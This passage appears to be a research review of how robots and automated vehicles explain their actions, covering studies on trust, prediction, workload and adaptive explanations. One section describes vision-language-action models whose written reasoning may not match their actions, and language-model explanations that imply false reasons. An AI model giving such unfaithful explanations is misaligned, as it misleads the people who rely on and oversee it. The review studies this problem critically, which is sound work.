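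The closest evidence comes from *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), in which people talked while driving with either an assistant based on ChatGPT or one that followed a script. Drivers reported more emotional trust in the ChatGPT assistant (3.77 vs. 2.63). Cognitive trust, which is based on judgments of a partner's competence and dependability, did not differ significantly (4.82 vs. 4.64), although drivers rated the ChatGPT assistant as more competent. These results don't show whether drivers would believe the assistant's explanation of a sudden stop, which is worth testing because text from language models can be persuasive.

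### Passengers without controls

A robotaxi passenger who distrusts the car can't take over the driving. Waymo asks front-seat riders not to touch any controls except the passenger screen. Waymo's *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" button, which makes the car look for a safe place to stop, and another that calls support.

Koo and colleagues' safety result does not apply to robotaxi passengers, who do not steer. The conflict between the safest message and the most pleasant one also matters much less, because a passenger who relaxes does not affect how the car drives. Comfort can therefore matter more in a robotaxi, except when the passenger has to do something, such as brace for a sudden stop or wait for a cyclist to pass before opening the door.

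Du and colleagues' participants sat in the driver's seat but never had to drive, so their preference for advance explanations may well hold for passengers. Their results on anxiety are a poorer guide because the simulator did not move, so nobody felt the car brake, and nobody could get hurt. Kaufman and colleagues' findings on comfort and confidence could also apply to passengers, although real rides last longer than 30 seconds and give people more driving to judge. The share who would rather take control does not transfer to robotaxis, where passengers cannot take over the driving. Passengers with the same distrust would instead end rides or not book them.

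Riders may also have different questions in real cars than in simulated ones. Deng and He note that experiments with a hidden human driver can't faithfully reproduce how robotaxis drive. Their interviewees complained of long waits while the car let others go first, and of hard braking when other drivers cut in. Robotaxi riders may ask "Why aren't we moving?" more often than "Why did we swerve?", and a status line that stays on the screen suits the first question better than a single announcement.

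The car behaved sensibly in all the experiments that compared ways of explaining its actions. Like the experiments with justified detours and refusals, they therefore did not test whether explanations help people recognize when a robot is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving passengers in a driving simulator a pull-over button and having the car sometimes stop for pedestrians who do not exist. A passenger who noticed that the screen read "yielding to pedestrians" on an empty street would have good reason to press the button.

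## Service robots: comparing kinds of explanation

Robots that cook, fetch or guide people around a building usually have more time to explain their actions than automated cars, which often have only a second or two and so mostly use messages a few words long. Designers of these robots can therefore choose between a short reason and a full account, and between speech, text and a picture on a screen. Experiments comparing these options have mostly asked people which explanation they like or how much they trust the robot afterwards. Fewer have tested whether people can use an explanation to predict what the robot will do next or to correct its mistakes.

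### One pancake, five explanations

Suppose a kitchen robot turns a pancake with a spatula. The explanations below are based on a scenario from Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026).

| Kind | Explanation | What it helps an onlooker predict |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "The first side is done." | When the robot will turn the next pancake |
| Goal | "I am making pancakes." | Roughly what it will do for the next few minutes |
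| Contrast with tossing the pancake | "I have a spatula." | That it may toss the pancake if the spatula is missing |
| Full account | "I am making pancakes, this side is done and I have a spatula." | All of these, if the onlooker takes it all in |
| Visual display | A diagram of the recipe with the current step lit up | The next step |

A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons the robot did one thing rather than a particular alternative. This keeps the explanation short, but it helps only if the robot picks the alternative the person had in mind. For example, if someone wonders why the robot didn't wait longer, "I have a spatula" doesn't answer the question.

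### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared several displays for a robot that opens bottles with safety caps. This task is difficult to learn by watching, because video doesn't show how hard a person pushes on the cap. The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that recorded the position of the hand and the forces on it.

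The robot combined two models. A symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. At each step, a haptic (touch) model used the forces on the robot's gripper to estimate how likely a human demonstrator would be to take each possible action next. The robot then chose the action that best fitted both these probabilities and the planner's learned sequences.

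Five groups of 30 people watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw the planner's steps as the robot went through them, the third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased, and the fourth saw both displays. After each video, the fifth group read a short text that explained the success or failure, for instance by listing the key actions as "pushing the cap three times and twisting the cap three times."

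Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any display and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The supplement by Edmonds and colleagues gives the averages.

| Shown with the videos | Trust (0–100) | Next action predicted correctly |
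|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary afterwards | 70.1 | 59.3% |

People who saw the planner's steps, with or without the forces, trusted the robot significantly more than people who saw only the videos or read the summary. Both groups also predicted its actions better than people who saw only the videos. A strict correction for the ten possible comparisons between groups would leave only these two improvements in prediction (p = 0.002 and 0.004) significant, so the evidence that the steps improved understanding is stronger than the evidence that they raised trust.

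Correct prediction is a better measure of objective understanding than of trust, because a person may predict a robot accurately and distrust it for that very reason. Edmonds and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a second measure of trust. In their experiment, the text summary produced the lowest trust, but people who read it predicted the robot's actions 11 percentage points better than people who saw only the videos. The summary was less detailed than the display of steps and came later, so the experiment can't show which of these differences lowered trust.

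The robot opened significantly more bottles with both models than with either alone, and each model alone did about equally well. The haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle with the most complex lock. Yet showing people the forces did not raise trust significantly, while showing them the steps did. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that contribute most to its performance are not necessarily the ones that make people trust it.

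The six-point difference in trust between the two displays was not significant, so the contrast between them is uncertain. Even without that contrast, trust scores could mislead a manufacturer choosing software. Showing the forces as well as the steps raised trust by less than one point, so the manufacturer might remove the haptic model, although the robot would open fewer bottles without it.

Participants were not asked which explanation they preferred, although in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, two of the researchers interpret the results as a preference for step-by-step explanations. Participants were also not asked to predict whether the robot would open the bottle, which someone who needs the medicine would most want to know.

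### Limits, apologies and goals

In *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors*, Eder, Konczol and colleagues (2024) compared six types of explanation for the navigation decisions of robots that move among people. They measured trust, satisfaction, situation awareness, likeability, understandability and perceived usefulness, and added up each type's ranks on the six measures. Constraint-based explanations, which refer to a limit on what the robot can do, such as a doorway too narrow for it, generally scored high on every measure. Apologetic explanations scored poorly on all of them.

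Adding up the ranks gives an overall order, but it counts likeability as heavily as situation awareness and a narrow lead as heavily as a wide one. Apologies scored low here, whereas the tangram robot's vague apology raised trust after it had made a mistake. A robot that takes a longer route because a doorway is too narrow has done nothing wrong, and an apology doesn't tell people about the doorway.

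Explanations that give only a robot's high-level goal are not very useful when the robot does something unexpected. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people rated six kinds of explanation for surprising behaviour by a household robot, and goal-only explanations scored 1.59 out of 5 for usefulness. For example, "I am making dinner" doesn't explain why a robot left the kitchen halfway through cooking.

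The kind of explanation people prefer also depends on what they plan to do with it. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes, compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have led to a different result. People had no overall favourite, but preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactual ones when they wanted control or a way to fix something. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024) adds that users' characteristics affect how useful they find a household robot's statements about its beliefs and goals.

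### Contrastive against full explanations

Winikoff's robots use belief-desire-intention, a common design for autonomous systems in which a program has goals, plans for reaching them and conditions under which each plan applies. Such a robot can explain an action by listing the relevant goals, conditions and preferences. To answer a contrastive question, which asks why it chose one action rather than another, it gives only the reasons that help explain why it rejected the alternative.

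In Winikoff's example, a robot can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the robot fetches its own. A full explanation of why it did so contains six reasons:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was not in her office;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee;
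- it preferred using its own card to borrowing one.

If someone asks why the robot fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the answer includes only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The other four reasons are left out because they would apply equally to a borrowed card. If the person names no alternative, the program works out the answer for every plausible alternative and includes any reason that appears in at least one of those answers.

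Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of plans to measure how much shorter contrastive answers are than full explanations. Once the full explanations exceeded ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer.

People then read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each group of about 35 people saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. The contrastive explanations in the table are slightly shortened.

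| What the robot did | Contrastive explanation | Which kind people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home. | Contrastive |
| Mixed the batter by hand | I do not have a mixer. | Contrastive |
| Turned the pancake with a spatula | I have a spatula. | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | I did not charge the battery because I was not at the station. | Full |
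| Handed over supplies | I am with the responder and have the supplies, which are not yet delivered. | No significant preference |
| Flew towards the depot | I do not have the supplies and am not at the depot. | No significant preference |

In the two cases where people preferred the full version, the contrastive one left out the main reason, which was that the pancake was ready to turn in one case and that the drone's battery was low in the other. The drone had agreed to guide a rescue worker, who would presumably ask why it was leaving, not why it was flying to the charging station instead of charging in mid-air. Winikoff suggests that the pancake explanation also failed because it answered the wrong question, since few people would have expected the robot to toss the pancake.

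Even so, people who saw only contrastive explanations did not rate them as lower in quality or as lacking detail. But these participants had already learned from the scene descriptions that the pancake was ready and the battery was low, so they could supply the missing information themselves. A rescue worker watching the drone fly away could not do that, so the ratings don't rule out that the short form omits something useful.

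Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones for both robots, with a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. People who saw no explanation also gave higher median trust ratings than those who saw full ones, but the difference was not significant. In two of the six scenes, they were significantly more confident that the robot had acted correctly. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations can lower trust.

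Clumsy wording may also have contributed. The pancake robot's full explanation for taking ingredients from the cupboard included both that it had not collected the ingredients and that it had not collected everything it needed. In two of the drone's three scenes, the full explanation gave the drone's task as guiding a responder, but the scene described a delivery of supplies. The contrastive explanations left out this apparent mistake. Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose short and long trust ratings disagreed too much. Trust was one of the outcomes, so this could have affected the comparison.

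Both robots behaved sensibly in every scene, so more trust was appropriate. But the study, like the experiments with automated cars, did not include a robot that was making a mistake. How well people thought they understood the robots differed significantly in only one of the six scenes, and the study did not test whether people could predict what the robots would do. Winikoff cites an earlier experiment with automated vehicles that comes closer to testing whether explanations are useful. In that experiment, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding, but they helped people work out who was accountable for a collision or a near miss.

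### A robot guide dog that talks

A language model can turn a robot's data into natural sentences without anyone writing templates. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this on a four-legged robot that led people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. A camera program listed nearby objects and their distances, and the navigation software supplied the planned path. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 turned these data into spoken messages of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right."

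Twelve people each tried three versions. Two of them were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

| The robot described | How often | Satisfaction with explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Every 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | Every 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and route, using a longer record from the camera | Every 2 seconds | 3.26 |

People were more satisfied with the second version than with the third, the only significant difference in overall scores. They also trusted the second version more (3.81 against 3.49), but this difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Describing the route as well as the obstacles raised satisfaction by 0.44 points, which was also not significant after correction. No version described only the route, so the experiment can't show how much describing the obstacles added.

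The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report the overload that sighted people felt when the robot spoke every two seconds. They also liked hearing about an obstacle more than once, first when it was far away and again when it was close. The averages seem to favour fewer messages, but they mostly reflect people who are unused to walking without sight, so they are a poor guide to how often the robot should speak to its intended users.

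Satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot correlated at 0.949, so they shared about 90% of their variation. Young and colleagues infer that better explanations are critical for building trust, but the correlation can't establish this. People answered both sets of questions on the same form after the same walk, and the trust questions covered communication, including whether the robot gave appropriate information. Someone who enjoyed the walk, or who tends to give high ratings, would have scored both highly. The two questionnaires may therefore have largely measured the same general impression.

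That impression did not always match the robot's reliability. The versions that described the route sometimes announced turns that did not exist. The camera program did not detect walls or support beams, and some participants bumped into them. Yet the two participants who were blind or visually impaired both praised the robot's definite way of speaking, and one said it "knew what it was talking about, it wasn't guessing."

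### Why a fluent sentence may not give the robot's reason

The guide dog's navigation software planned the path. The language model received the planned route and a list of objects, and combined them in a sentence. If there was a chair on the left and the route turned right, the model could write "Chair on left, moving right," which suggests that the robot is turning because of the chair. But the software may have planned the turn because the hallway bends, in which case the implied reason would be false even though both halves of the sentence were true. An engineer could check by removing the chair and seeing whether the planned path changes.

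One might expect this problem to disappear if the same model wrote the explanation and controlled the robot. Vision-language-action models do both: they take in camera images and an instruction, and produce movements. Some first write out a plan in words, known as a chain of thought. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how such models learn from demonstrations labelled with written plans. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

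total error = text error + *w* × action error

where *w* sets how much the action error counts. The text error is small when the model's words match the written plan, and the action error is small when its movements match the demonstration. Neither term directly checks whether the movements carry out the words. A model can therefore learn to write a sensible plan and then do something else, a mismatch that *Do What You Say* calls a faithfulness gap.

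*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests whether a robot's action depends on its written reasoning. The researchers stop the reasoning after *i* steps, make the model act at once, and compare this action, A*i*, with the action A that it chooses after the complete text:

dependence on the remaining steps = |A − A*i*|

A large difference means that the remaining text affected the action, but it does not prove that the text gives the true reason for the action. The difference was small when the model had to act before writing any reasoning, so it would have done much the same thing without its explanation. The researchers think this is because they built the model from an earlier one that had learned to act without reasoning.

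Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves what the robot does, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how it decides. When people evaluated an advanced driving model, better reasoning was not consistently accompanied by a better path. They then trained a separate program, Pinocchio, to score whether the reasoning matched what the model observed and whether each step followed from the last. Training a model to earn high scores made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in a scene as an advanced existing model. This is encouraging, but Pinocchio measures faithfulness only indirectly, because reasoning can match the scene and be logically consistent without determining what the robot did.

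Experiments with people rarely check whether a robot's explanations match its internal reasoning. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies related to how people and robots infer each other's beliefs and intentions. All eight included evaluations by people, but none checked for this match, so a false but plausible explanation could have done as well as a true one.

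### Catching errors with words or with numbers

There is little evidence from robots on whether fluent explanations stop people from noticing mistakes, but Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with on-screen AI advice in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Students solved either visual puzzles, which involved completing a pattern of shapes, or written logic problems from a law school admission test. The AI answered six of every ten problems correctly. Each row of the table covers 20 people, who saw 80 wrong answers in total.

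| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Written logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Written logic | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Written logic | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
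| Written logic | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people corrected more than twice as many errors with probabilities as with fluent explanations (30 of 80 against 13). But the overall difference between the four kinds of AI support in that experiment fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so people did not see the same errors. In a separate experiment with 27 students, explanations of visual puzzles made them more confident but not more accurate, as the uninformative history did for operators of inspection robots.

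The written problems gave the opposite result. People who saw the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and the groups differed significantly (p < 0.001). They solved 72.5% of the problems and were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit written problems. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text of the problem, but in a visual task has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The AI's probabilities also differed between the tasks. On the written problems, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so people had little warning of the error, as with an overconfident scout robot.

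If this account is right, the value of a robot's spoken explanation depends on whether the listener can check it. A sighted person can see whether there is a chair on the left, but not whether the chair made the robot turn. A blind person may not be able to check either claim.

### Liking, predicting and correcting

The experiments with a preferred or highly rated explanation mostly did not test whether it was useful. The table lists what each study measured.

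| Study | Preference or satisfaction | Trust | Predicting or correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonds and colleagues, medicine bottles | No | Yes | Predicting the next action |
| Eder and colleagues, navigation | Satisfaction, likeability, perceived usefulness | Yes | Neither, though situation awareness is related |
| Winikoff, pancakes and rescue | Preference, perceived quality | Yes | Neither |
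| Young and colleagues, guide dog | Satisfaction | Yes | Neither |
| Cohen and colleagues, AI advice | Perceived clarity | Yes | Correcting wrong answers |

Ratings can be a misleading guide to how useful an explanation is. Among the groups that solved visual puzzles, trust ratings did not differ significantly, although people given fluent explanations corrected the fewest errors. On the written problems, the highest-rated explanations were also the most useful. A designer who had only the ratings could not tell whether they reflected the explanations' usefulness.

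*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) measures usefulness more directly, with a real robot arm that has learned an inaccurate version of what a person wants. The arm asks the person to demonstrate the task again. It either asks without context, first shows what it would currently do, or states which feature of the task it is unsure about. The researchers judge each kind of request by how closely the robot's goals match the person's after it learns from the new demonstrations. This measure would reveal when people like an explanation but still give demonstrations that teach the robot poorly.

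An experimenter could test the pancake robot in a similar way, first hiding the spatula and asking people what the robot will do, then having the robot start to turn a pancake that is still raw and seeing who stops it. People who had heard "I have a spatula" should be better at predicting what the robot will do. "The first side is done" should help more with knowing when to stop it, because anyone can look at the pancake and see that it isn't done.

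## Robot team-mates: how much detail suits beginners and experts

Someone who is only watching a robot turn a pancake can give its explanation their full attention, but a person who shares a task with a robot has to take time from the task to read or listen. Whether an explanation is worth that time may depend on how well the person already knows the work.

### Building a house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. A human and an automated partner had to complete an 89-piece house as quickly as possible. The partner could chop wood, mine stone and craft some items, but only the human could build. The partner chose each action using a small decision tree with two yes-or-no questions, on matters such as how much wood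 was in store or what the human was doing.

The screen showed either nothing about these decisions, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the whole tree with the current path highlighted. People in all three conditions could also see the partner's view of the game.

In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the game stopped and they answered questions on the three parts of situation awareness.

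| Example question | Status phrase, compared with nothing | Decision tree, compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing: what is the robot doing now? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Understanding: does it consider how much wood is in the chest? | Better | Better, and better than the status phrase |
| Foreseeing: what will it do next? | No significant difference | Better |

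These people only watched. In another experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, first alone and then once with each display. Paleja and colleagues told them they would work with three different partners, though all three ran the same program. The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

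Novices finished fastest with the status phrase, and they were no faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. The tree had given people who only watched the best understanding, but it did not speed up either group of builders. Both groups still rated the partner with the tree as more intelligent and a better team-mate than the partner with no explanation.

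### Time spent reading

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more time attending to explanations than they gained from knowing the robot better. The robot may already have behaved as an experienced player would expect. In a hypothetical build with 100 status phrases, each taking a second to read, a novice who uses them to avoid chopping wood that the robot is already chopping might save 180 seconds and finish 80 seconds sooner than without them. An expert who would have guessed most of the robot's actions might save only 40 seconds and finish a minute later. If each phrase were replaced by a decision tree that took two seconds to read and saved no more time, even the novice would finish 20 seconds later than with no explanations.

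The evidence for this account is indirect, since nobody measured where the builders looked. Experts who saw only how the partner chose its actions finished sooner than experts who also saw how it inferred what they were doing. That fits the account, but the two groups were made up of different people and had only 17 experts between them. Workload scores on the NASA-TLX did not differ between displays. Reading the extra detail could still have slowed the builders, since some of the students who chose between plans for several vehicles also slowed down without reporting more workload.

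The split between experts and novices also needs more support. Paleja and colleagues made it after looking at the building times, and the slowdown among experts was only just significant (t = 2.09, p ≈ 0.04).

Two later experiments did not find the same pattern. In the master's thesis *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) gave 42 people explanations with differing amounts of detail in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Zhou grouped the participants into three levels of gaming expertise and found no evidence that matching the amount of detail to expertise improved their experience.

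In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used Overcooked-AI, a fast cooking game in which two players make and serve soup. Their automated player had learned the game by trial and error. One part of its program chose among 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and another carried out the movements. The explanations reported the chosen subtask, which directed the player's movements. In a pilot test, people could not keep up with an explanation at every step, so the final version gave one only at moments that mattered for coordination.

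Among 38 people who received explanations as text, as speech or not at all, explanations had no significant effect on performance. With about a dozen people per group, only a large effect would have shown up. Many participants were also experienced gamers, the group that had gained least from explanations in Minecraft.

Spoken explanations weakened people's sense of a bond with their partner, while text did not. Fernandes and Sardinha think a voice leads people to expect a real partner, which this program could not be. The program chose its subtask again at every step, so it could announce that it was fetching an onion and switch to another subtask a moment later. A person who had planned around the announcement could reasonably feel let down.

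Novices may also need help using information that experts understand at once. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment by Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored a robot's stated confidence. The scout robot's partners used confidence figures well, but they learned after every building whether the robot had been right.

### An explanation as a compressed description

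A phrase and a whole tree are two fixed amounts of detail. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) presents a way to vary the amount gradually. It treats an explanation as a compressed description of the robot's objectives.

Engineers often write those objectives as a reward function, which scores each situation:

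R(s) = ωᵀΦ(s)

Here s is the state of the world, Φ(s) is a list of its features and ω is a list of weights. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. An explanation can describe every feature separately or put several in one group. The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X stands for the features, Y for the reward and Z for the groups that the explanation uses. I(Y; Z) is informativeness, the number of bits of information that the groups give about the reward. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) I(X; Z) is complexity, the number of bits that the groups keep about the original features. β sets the penalty for complexity, so a higher β favours fewer, broader groups.

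Suppose a delivery robot crosses four equally common kinds of ground. Its reward is +4 for path or gravel, −2 for grass and −6 for mud. The last column of the table gives the distortion, which is the average squared error of someone who knows only which group the ground belongs to and guesses that group's average reward.

| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Formula with β = 0.5 | Distortion |
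|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path / gravel / grass / mud | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path and gravel / grass / mud | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Path and gravel / grass and mud | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Path and mud / gravel and grass | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 17 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The robot gives path and gravel the same value, so merging them simplifies the explanation without making it less accurate. The version with three groups is therefore the best. It might read, "I like paths and gravel, avoid grass, and avoid mud most of all."

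A busy partner may be able to take in only one bit. In an example this simple, no value of β makes two groups the single best choice, so a designer would instead fix the complexity at one bit and pick the grouping with the least distortion. The resulting explanation is "I prefer hard ground to soft." Grouping path with mud is just as brief but hardly more useful to the listener than no explanation. Sanneman and colleagues propose the same procedure for real users, finding the complexity that matches the highest acceptable workload and then minimising distortion.

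### Where the predictions held

Sanneman and colleagues expected people to understand the reward function less well as distortion rose, and their workload to rise with complexity. They tested this online with two kinds of task. In one, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward, and people planned a route that collected as much reward as possible. In the other, rewards depended on how blue a colour was, and people planned a route past coloured samples. The explanations were maps that divided the grid or the colours into one to eight regions.

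After each explanation, people ranked features by importance, drew the best route they could find and filled in the NASA-TLX. The researchers analysed data from 45 people for each kind of task. The table shows correlations, and "n.s." marks those that were not significant.

| Task | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, rewards change gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (n.s.) |
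| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, rewards change gradually | −0.47 | n.s. | 0.24 (n.s.) |
| Colours, rewards jump | −0.40 | n.s. | 0.18 (n.s.) |

The ranking prediction held in every case. This is the least surprising result, since people can hardly rank features correctly from a map that groups them wrongly. In separate analyses, the workload prediction held only for the random grid. The effect became significant for both kinds of task when the researchers pooled the two reward functions and accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others.

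Distortion did not predict how well people planned routes past the colours. Some people found the best route by luck. The map of colours was also separate from the grid where people drew the route, so they had to transfer the information between them. The formula measures how much information an explanation contains, but not how much searching or translating people must do to use it.

Participants had no time limit, and no robot was moving while they studied the maps. The experiment therefore supports a link between detail and effort, but it did not test the loss of time that Paleja and colleagues suspect. The method also assumes that the designer knows the true reward function, but the designer may not know it if the robot learned its behaviour.

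As with the operators' displays, more information does not always mean more work. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations of a learning agent reported more trust and lower workload than people who received none, and took about as long to do the task. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 participants did tasks in Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings in few trials. Explanations lowered mental demand and effort, and workload did not differ between the three formats. A short explanation can therefore take less effort than none, though the grid task suggests that each further detail adds effort.

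### Adapting the explanation to the person

If the right amount of detail differs between people and moments, a robot could try to adjust its explanations to suit. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, compared three ways of adjusting them. Each of 60 people had eight minutes to rescue victims in a simulated disaster area with an automated partner called RescueBot. When RescueBot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do. It could also give its confidence in the suggestion, the main reason for it, and what would happen if the person did otherwise.

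One version of RescueBot chose these additions at random. The other three gave more of them when they estimated that the person's trust was falling, the team's score was falling behind, or the person's workload was low.

| Basis for adapting | Significant differences from random explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust | Higher trust |
| Workload | Higher trust (3.77 against 3.43 out of 5) |
| Performance | Higher satisfaction (4.23 against 3.74 out of 5), lower score (19.2 against 25.0) |

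The version that adapted to performance had the opposite of its intended effect. It gave the longest explanations to people who were doing badly, and Verhagen and colleagues think that reading them took time and lowered their scores further. If so, each drop in score gave them still more to read. People still preferred these explanations to random ones.

All these results are tentative. Each group had 15 people, and comparing three versions on five measures makes 15 comparisons. None of the differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons.

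The version that adapted to trust judged trust by how many suggestions the person followed, and answered rejections with more reasons. If a person used good judgement and rejected a bad suggestion, this version would count the rejection as a loss of trust and give more reasons to persuade them. The researchers had based these reasons on the decisions and reasons that nine people gave when they faced the same dilemmas, not on the robot's own calculations.

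A bachelor's thesis on the version that adapted to workload, Lei (2022), in *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, gives its exact rule:

workload = ½ (0.2 × time occupied + 0.8 × task switching) + ½ (0.5 × severity + 0.5 × time pressure)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. Severity is 1/3 for walking, 2/3 for clearing an obstacle and 1 for carrying a victim. If someone clearing an obstacle has been busy for half of the last minute (0.5), with task switching at 0.4 and time pressure at 0.6, the estimated workload is about 0.53. At workloads up to 0.25, RescueBot gave a suggestion, a confidence figure, a reason and the alternative outcome. It dropped the alternative outcome above 0.25, the reason above 0.5 and the confidence figure above 0.75, which left only the suggestion.

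People ignored 16% of suggestions from the version that adapted to workload, compared with 29% from the random version, but they scored no better (24.2 against 25.0) and did not rate their workload lower (54 against 49 out of 100). Adapting to workload seems to have made people more willing to follow suggestions without making the team more effective. The rule also removes the confidence figure when people are busiest, which is when they have the least time to check a suggestion themselves.

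A robot can adapt the wording of its explanations as well as their length. In *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks*, Groß, Richter and colleagues (2025) had a small humanoid robot, NAO, guide 30 people through preparing medicines on a touchscreen. Half heard only plain instructions, such as "Crush the pill." For the others, the robot tracked their eyes for a second after describing the patient, to estimate whether they already knew which tool to use. If they seemed about to choose the wrong one, it could say "Do not break the pill, crush it." It also took their earlier errors into account and sometimes hesitated ("mhm") to give them time.

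The error rate was almost 23% lower with the adaptive robot, though people tended to react more slowly. Fewer errors are worth the slower reactions when preparing medicine, but not in a race to build a house. The comparison does not show that adapting caused the lower error rate, because the plain robot never warned anyone against the wrong action. A third robot that always gave the warning would have separated the effect of adapting from the effect of the warning.

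Adapting can also make a robot less predictable. In a very small pilot for *StretchBot* (2026), people rated an assistive robot's adaptive guidance as more adaptable than a fixed script (3.67 against 1.67) but trusted it less (2.67 against 3.33). *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) instead uses a language model to shorten a kitchen robot's explanations according to what the user already knows. The researchers evaluated it on synthetic data, so it is still unknown whether real users would miss what the model leaves out.

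### Dominoes, with time to listen

Reading a robot's explanations adds almost no burden if the robot waits for a break to give them. In *Explanations from a Robotic Partner Build Trust on the Robot's Decisions*, Javaid and Estivill-Castro (2021) had 63 people play dominoes in groups of three with a NAO robot. The robot and one person played against the other two. In some groups, the robot explained its moves between matches, saying, for instance, that it had played a double early because doubles are hard to get rid of. In others, it also explained the rules and gave tips. The remaining groups got no explanations but played three matches instead of two.

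The table gives average trust before and after, and the number of people who said the robot's decisions made them nervous. The paper also breaks down final trust by whether people had a human or a robot partner, so readers can calculate a second average from those figures.

| | Trust before | Trust after | Trust after, from the breakdown | Nervous after one match | Nervous later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
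| No explanations | 50.3 | 69.9 | 77.7 | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Reasons for moves | 54.0 | 77.1 | 70.2 | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Reasons, rules and tips | 52.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 | 22 of 33 | 5 of 33 |

Javaid and Estivill-Castro conclude that explanations increased trust. Their main figures support this, although trust also rose by about 20 points without explanations, and by only about three points more when the robot gave just its reasons. But the figures in the breakdown rank the groups without explanations highest. Unless someone can reconcile the two sets of figures, the study is weak evidence about trust, though its evidence for a drop in nervousness is clearer.

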